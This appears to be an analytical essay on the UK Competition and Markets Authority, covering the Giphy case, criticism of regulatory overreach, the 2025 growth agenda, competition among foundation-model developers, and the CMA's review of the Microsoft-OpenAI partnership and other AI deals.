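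The concern about access to GIFs was better founded, because Facebook's rivals already used Giphy and had only one good alternative, Google's. Even so, few people seem likely to leave Snapchat over its GIFs. Facebook offered to keep supplying other apps, but the CMA rejected the offer, partly because someone would have had to police it for years.

The fall in price does not settle the argument, because Shutterstock was buying from a seller that had been ordered to sell, and Giphy had lost its advertising revenue. Giphy told the CMA in 2022 that GIFs had gone out of fashion with younger users, although it was arguing against a sale at the time. Coscelli had wanted a lower standard of proof for this sort of deal, in which a small chance of a serious rival might be worth protecting. The inquiry group blocked the deal under the ordinary standard by treating the lost effort to compete as the harm.

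### The charge of overreach

Nicholas Levy, a partner at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, set out the critics' case most fully in *The harder line* (The In-House Lawyer, 2022). He counted about seven deals that the CMA had blocked or caused companies to abandon in the three years before the Brexit vote, and more than 30 in the five years after it, a rise from roughly two a year to six. Levy complained that the CMA claimed jurisdiction over deals that would once have escaped it, including some involving companies with "next to no turnover in the UK". It distrusted promises about future conduct, and had blocked two deals that the European Commission approved with remedies. It also ordered companies to keep their businesses separate worldwide while it investigated. In the Giphy case, the CMA fined Facebook £50 million for refusing to report fully on its compliance with such an order.

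Levy's figures are hard to dismiss, even though his clients are companies that want their mergers cleared. Brexit accounts for only part of the rise, because the CMA did not take over the UK side of the largest deals from Brussels until January 2021. The jurisdiction complaint also has some merit. ITIF points out that Giphy had no UK revenue and Facebook had no GIF library, yet the CMA found that the two companies overlapped. It did so by counting apps and websites where people can search for and share GIFs, a category few companies would have anticipated.

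Answering critics who called the CMA the "world's policeman", Coscelli told Bloomberg that "every intervention has winners and losers" and that complaints from the losers were a sign of "us doing our job". That explains the complaints, but not why Britain should rule on a deal between two American companies. A better answer is that a merger can hurt people in the UK even if the target earns no money there. Giphy had no UK revenue, but a great many people in the UK used it.

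He was more forthcoming on a podcast with Levy, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Antitrust Review Episode 1* (2022) dates to 23 August. According to City A.M.'s *Outgoing CMA chief still has 'anxiety' about the path of competition regulator* (2022), Coscelli praised the CMA's merger work but criticised how long its antitrust cases took. He said the CMA was reviewing its past merger decisions, and that agencies should be "open about previous mistakes". He also defended the UK's independence from the European Commission, arguing that a company which meets EU standards does not automatically meet British ones. As in his farewell piece, he defended blocking the Sainsbury's and Asda merger, saying the decision was right at the time and "probably even more so now" that food prices were rising.

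Eben and Reader (2025), two academics at the University of Glasgow, call the CMA's reputation for overreach "largely ill-founded" in *The big growth reset in competition law*. They note that the Furman panel had asked for more scrutiny of digital mergers, and that the CMA could have stepped up its interventions more than it did. They also cite an analysis by Frontier Economics, a consultancy, of the CMA's reluctance to accept promises about conduct. The consultancy argues that this reluctance may have led the CMA to clear deals outright in marginal cases where no sale of assets would work. But people remember the few global deals it blocked. The most damaging of those was Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, which the CMA first prohibited in April 2023, nine months after Coscelli left.

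### The growth policy

The Labour government elected in July 2024 made economic growth its priority and told regulators to help. In October the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told international investors he would "rip out" bureaucracy that blocked investment. The government then asked each regulator for five ideas to boost business confidence. Ministers found the CMA's reply, which largely repeated its draft annual plan, "particularly disappointing", according to press reports that Eben and Reader cite. A week later, in January 2025, ministers forced out the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and made Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, interim chair.

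Coscelli discussed the new policy that April in the Rethinking Antitrust podcast *The CMA Adopts a Growth Agenda*. Eben and Reader cite his view that Labour, when in opposition, had generally supported the CMA. He also recalled that early in his tenure senior Conservative ministers had told the CMA to be "more interventionist" to help ordinary consumers, which he put down to how they read the Brexit vote. He acknowledged that businesses, especially blue-chip investors, had often given the threat of CMA enforcement as a reason not to invest in the UK.

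These recollections make the events of 2025 look less like a break with the past. If Coscelli is right, ministers were already pressing the CMA in 2016 or soon after, but in the opposite direction. This account is convenient for him because it spreads responsibility for the tougher policy to politicians. But he also conceded a point he had dismissed in 2022, when he described complaints as the grumbling of losers. The complaints do not prove that investment fell, and as Eben and Reader point out, companies have strong motives to exaggerate them.

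The CMA's new approach is called "the 4Ps", for pace, predictability, proportionality and process. In May 2025 the government gave the CMA a formal steer to prioritise growth and investment where it had discretion. Eben and Reader think that much of the reform was under way before Bokkerink left, and that his removal was mainly a signal to investors. Sarah Cardell, Coscelli's successor, told MPs in July that some people saw the CMA as the "merger policeman of the world". She said that the facts did not support this perception, but that the CMA had to change it.

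By 2026 some critics were accusing the CMA of doing too little rather than too much. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* (2026) reports that Gurr won a five-year term as chair in February, after a committee of MPs had questioned his independence and the CMA's weak enforcement. The CMA had opened fewer initial merger reviews that financial year than in any other under the current regime. It had once planned to expand the Digital Markets Unit to 200 staff, but the unit had shrunk by 16% since the digital markets regime began, to 62. Gurr has reportedly stepped aside from any decision on whether to investigate Amazon under that regime. The CMA denies that it is retreating, and the CMA's *The role of modern competition policy in an uncertain world* notes that its fines for breaches of competition law in 2025 were the second highest in its history.

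In September 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think-tank, asked the government for a new steer stating that "proactive, rapid and bold enforcement is pro-growth". Lawson's blog post on the launch event, *CMA* (2026), quotes the government's reply that it backs the CMA to use its tools as robustly as it considers necessary. Hayter, the CMA's head of digital markets, welcomed that support in his speech at the event, *On track* (2026), and left the question of a new steer to ministers.

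## Foundation models, AI partnerships and the tools to deal with them

Coscelli left office four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he has said very little in public about AI since. The main record is *Live from London*, a blog post by his employer, Keystone, about an event it held on 29 September, apparently in 2025. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist and Keystone's chief scientific officer, gave the keynote. Coscelli then sat on a panel with Jonathan Kanter and Doha Mekki, who had each led the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice.

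The speakers expected several global companies to shape AI rather than one dominant company, though they thought some of today's largest technology companies would probably stay powerful. They reasoned that consumers and businesses want too many different things for one product to suit them all, and that rival governments will keep promoting their own countries' systems. They also warned of monopolisation and wanted authorities to act early enough to keep markets open.

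Keystone attributes these views to the speakers jointly. Coscelli appears to have published none of his own on foundation models, the large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. He discussed the UK's planned digital markets bill on a Euractiv podcast in January 2023 and the CMA's growth agenda on another podcast in 2025. The panel's call for early action matches what he argued in office. Its forecast is more surprising, because he used to stress how quickly digital markets tip towards monopoly.

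### Whether one company will dominate

The forecast is not very demanding, since three companies would satisfy it. The point about governments is also weaker than it looks. If American customers buy American models and Chinese customers buy Chinese ones, each customer is choosing from only some of the world's leading developers.

One reason to expect concentration is that a developer has to pay to train a model before it has any customers. If training costs £1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover £100 from each, while one with 200 million has to recover only £5. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. It may also learn from how people use its product, and if it already sells office software or a phone operating system, it can offer its model to customers who weren't looking for one.

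So far, this has not produced a monopoly in models. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Many of those may be too weak to matter. A better measure is how many developers offer the best performance available at some price, and that number rose from two to eight in three years. Developers usually held that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

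The OECD points out that lower prices do not always mean lower bills. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and AI agents carrying out long tasks use far more tokens than chatbots do. Falling prices also do not prove that competition will last, since companies may be selling at a loss, funded by investors, to win users.

Open-weight models add to the pressure. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The OECD finds that open development has lowered the cost of entry and pushed down established companies' prices, since customers will pay a leading developer extra only for what its model does better than a free one. But a developer can stop publishing its models at any time. The brief also warns that a company can build exclusive bundles of products around an open model, which would strengthen the first mover's lead.

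The supply of computing power is much more concentrated. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Those figures are three years old, but spending since then favours the same companies. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

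Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that even if knowledge of how to build models spreads freely, newcomers still need specialised infrastructure, and established companies can ration access to it. They therefore expect a concentrated market. Keystone staff took a milder view after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its low-cost models. They saw "competition and dynamism" among developers, but thought access to computing power and data would remain hugely important.

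Chip suppliers do not always gain from rationing. Nvidia sells to nearly every developer, and it would rather have many customers than a few giants that design their own chips. That may be one reason it is working with Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and others on open models, in a coalition described in GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. A cloud company that also owns a model, or a large stake in a developer, has more reason to hold rivals back.

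The panel has been right about models so far. Its forecast is less reassuring about the market as a whole, because eight leading developers could all still depend on the same three or four suppliers.

### The CMA's concern about partnerships

In May 2023 the CMA became the first competition authority to review foundation models, according to the survey *GenAI and Antitrust* (2025). In its first report that September, it proposed principles for a healthy market, including access to inputs, a diversity of models and real choice for customers. By its April 2024 update, the CMA was more worried. It feared that companies controlling chips, computing power or data would shut out rivals, that firms strong in consumer or business products would steer customers towards their own AI, and that partnerships would reinforce both advantages.

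An AI partnership is a deal in which a large technology firm gives a developer money, computing power or distribution without buying the developer outright. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, and called them an "interconnected web". According to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*, Sarah Cardell said the CMA had begun the work out of curiosity but now had "real concerns".

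Her emphasis had changed by November. In *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*, Cardell (2024) presented competition as a foundation of the government's growth mission and asked what the CMA could contribute to a thriving AI industry. This is compatible with her earlier position, but by then ministers were pressing the CMA to show that it welcomed investment.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

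The CMA can review a partnership as a merger only if one company gains control over another. UK law recognises three levels of control over a company's policy, which means its strategy and behaviour in the market:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect policy, for example through a veto that the other shareholders have to bargain around.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine policy without a legal majority, as when one shareholder has 40% of the votes and most of the others never vote.
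- **A controlling interest** is outright legal control, usually through more than half the votes.

The CMA can review a deal each time a company moves up a level, but not when its influence grows within the same level.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and more again in October 2024. These investments made it OpenAI's largest investor, according to the CMA's published decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft could not appoint a director, but for years it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. The two companies also shared revenue.

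The case began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, after giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft said it had hired Altman and would take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to do so, and within days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. On 8 December the CMA asked for comments on whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

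The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Altman's return. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives also put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors and did not have a decisive say in choosing the new ones.

Evidence from ordinary business counted more against Microsoft. Internal documents showed it using its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial plans, and it could also apply pressure through its control of computing power. In 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence. In September 2024 it gave a different account, describing Microsoft's position in five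 critical inputs, but the CMA redacted the details in its published decision.

OpenAI also acted against Microsoft's interests. It sold a business version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's customers, raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, the two companies loosened the exclusive supply arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity and remained the only supplier for the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could get much more of its computing power elsewhere, including through Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre venture.

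On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft had accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, so it had not moved to a higher level of control. There was therefore no relevant merger situation, and the CMA had no power to go further. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quotes the CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, as saying that the outcome was not "a clean bill of health".

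The CMA could not go back to 2019 either, because it normally has only four months to act after a deal completes or its main facts come out. Coscelli was running the CMA when Microsoft made its first two investments. The CMA says its staff saw no reason to investigate in 2019, when AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. That was a reasonable judgement, and a review then would almost certainly have cleared the deal. But the CMA faced the same difficulty Coscelli described with Instagram, where an authority has to assess a deal before anyone can see how much it matters. By the time the CMA could see how much Microsoft's investment mattered, Microsoft's early influence was a reason the case could not proceed.

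Some critics thought politics explained the outcome, since ministers had forced out the CMA's chair six weeks earlier. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because there is no clear line between the two levels of control and so much of the evidence is hidden. But the European Commission had already found in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, as Groza notes in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*. The loosening of the partnership also gave the CMA a real reason to stop. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* suggests that some of those changes may have been a response to the investigation. If so, the investigation achieved part of what a remedy would have, although the CMA had no power to order one.

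The length of the case is harder to defend. The CMA took 15 months to decide that it had no jurisdiction, although its timetable for an initial review is 40 working days. This was possible because, according to the official timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), everything before 4 March 2025 was preliminary. The formal inquiry opened that day and closed the next.

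### The other inquiries

The CMA examined four more deals with AI developers in 2024 and took none of them to an in-depth review.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Did not qualify, May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Qualified but cleared, September 2024 | No realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
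| Amazon and Anthropic | Did not qualify, September 2024 | The deal met neither of the size tests |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | Did not qualify, November 2024 | Alphabet, Google's parent, had not gained material influence |

Inflection was the only one of the five cases in which the CMA decided whether the deal would harm competition. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA treated this as taking over a business, so a company cannot escape merger control by recruiting a start-up's staff instead of buying its shares. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

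### Whether merger powers should go further

Article 19 (2024), a free-expression group writing with other civil society organisations, urged the CMA to investigate these deals before large technology companies "swallow up the next 20 years of computing innovation". It was concerned about the whole network of partnerships. A cloud company with stakes in several developers may gain from each even if it controls none. The company may see a start-up's technical plans, give its partners priority for chips during a shortage and make them less keen to work with rival clouds.

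The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), an American research group that is generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, replied that the partnerships increase competition because they give start-ups the capital and computing power to challenge today's leading developers. It added that the large companies may themselves be the strongest challengers to a new leader. OpenAI's early history supports the first point, since it probably could not have trained its models without another company's data centres, and few companies had enough of them.

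Groza compares AI with biotechnology in the 1990s, when companies with few alliances grew more slowly than well-connected ones. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because promising companies attract more partners, so the alliances may not explain their faster growth. Biotechnology start-ups could also choose among many drug companies, while an AI developer that needs a very large cluster of chips has only a few cloud providers to choose from. But Groza is right that the terms of a partnership matter more than its existence. A developer that can buy computing power anywhere and sell through any cloud is much less of a worry than one tied to its investor.

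Parliament could let the CMA review a large increase in influence within the same level of control, or give it more time to review a deal when a young company later becomes important. Either change would have helped with Microsoft and OpenAI. Coscelli's proposal for a lower standard of proof would not have helped, because the case ended before the CMA considered harm. The changes would put a burden on start-ups, because their investors would have to allow for the risk of a regulator reopening a deal years later, just as it became profitable.

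Wider powers also have little political support. Responding to the government's competition reforms, the International Center for Law & Economics describes the CMA's decision to block Microsoft's purchase of Activision as the symbol of a regime that put jurisdictional reach ahead of investors' confidence. Ministers seem closer to that view than to Article 19's. On balance, the case for a general extension is not strong, since the harm in these deals usually comes from a particular term, such as exclusivity, which the CMA can challenge without treating the whole partnership as a merger.

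### Abuse cases and the digital regime

The Competition Act covers some deals that are neither mergers nor cartels, so Groza's argument that competition law has no good tool for them is a little too strong. The Act prohibits other agreements that restrict competition, which can include exclusive supply, and it prohibits abuse of dominance. The CMA could use the prohibition on abuse of dominance if, say, a cloud company refused to supply chips to developers that competed with its partner. But it would first have to prove that the company was dominant, which is difficult when two or three large ones share the market. It would then have to show the effect on rivals, and by the end of the case the models in dispute would be several generations old.

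The digital markets regime works better where a company with strategic market status (SMS) brings AI into a market it already dominates. Google's AI Overviews, for example, summarise other people's websites above its search results. A reader who gets an answer from the summary may not visit the newspaper that reported it, so the newspaper loses advertising revenue. Until recently, a publisher could keep its articles out of the summaries only by giving up visibility in Google's ordinary results.

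In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of these AI features while staying in the ordinary search results, and making Google credit its sources properly. Under the digital regime, it imposed its conduct requirement on publishers' content that June, less than eight months after designating Google. Merger control would not have helped, since Google had not acquired anyone. In an abuse case, the CMA would have had to prove that a new feature, which many users like, broke the law.

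The rule may still help publishers less than they hope, because it lets them refuse but does not entitle them to payment. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can summarise another, so a small publisher has little bargaining power unless many others withdraw too.

The regime also covers only designated activities, so it applies to some AI products and not others. When the CMA designated Google in search, it included AI Overviews but left out Gemini, Google's separate chatbot. Macfarlanes expected the CMA to leave foundation models alone for a year or two because no developer clearly had enough market power. It expected the CMA to look at cloud services sooner, but the CMA has since turned to Microsoft's business software instead. That could still matter for AI, because Microsoft has built its Copilot chatbots into Windows and its office programs.

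OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to bring under the regime Coscelli argued for. The size requirement is becoming less of an obstacle as their revenues grow, but the CMA would also have to find that one of them had lasting market power, which it could hardly do while the lead changes every few months. The regime lets the CMA write rules before a company misbehaves, but only once the company is entrenched, so if the market for models tipped towards one company, the CMA would probably be late again. The alternative is to regulate companies that may be about to lose their lead, but this could protect them by burdening the next entrant as well.

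The OECD describes the same trade-off and recommends close monitoring. That is sensible but vague, since monitoring helps only if an authority is willing to act on what it finds. *Bottleneck Britain*, by IPPR, a think-tank that wants a bolder CMA, attributes the problem to senior politicians' lack of support for the 2024 Act, which it considers sound. The law seems strong enough for AI built into search, phones or office software. But better political support would not fill the gap in the law for partnerships between a cloud company and a developer, neither of which has SMS.

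### Cooperation between authorities

On 23 July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on competition in AI. The agencies named the same risks as the CMA's April report and agreed on the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice. They would share their understanding of the issues, but each would decide its own cases under its own law. This was close to what Coscelli had asked for in 2021, when he wanted regimes with a shared aim but not identical rules. Kanter, who later appeared on a panel with Coscelli, signed for the Department of Justice.

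The agreement depended heavily on the people who made it. By the end of January 2025 Kanter, Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission and the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager had all left office. That month Khan's agency published a report on AI partnerships which, according to Groza, warned that they could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers. Since then the authorities have mostly acted separately, as the German, European and British authorities did when they examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

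European and American antitrust officials still discuss AI with one another. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* covers remarks from September 2026 in which Europe's top enforcer raised the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official, asked to consider whether AI companies may work together on safety, wanted to hear more before deciding if such collaboration would be a concern.
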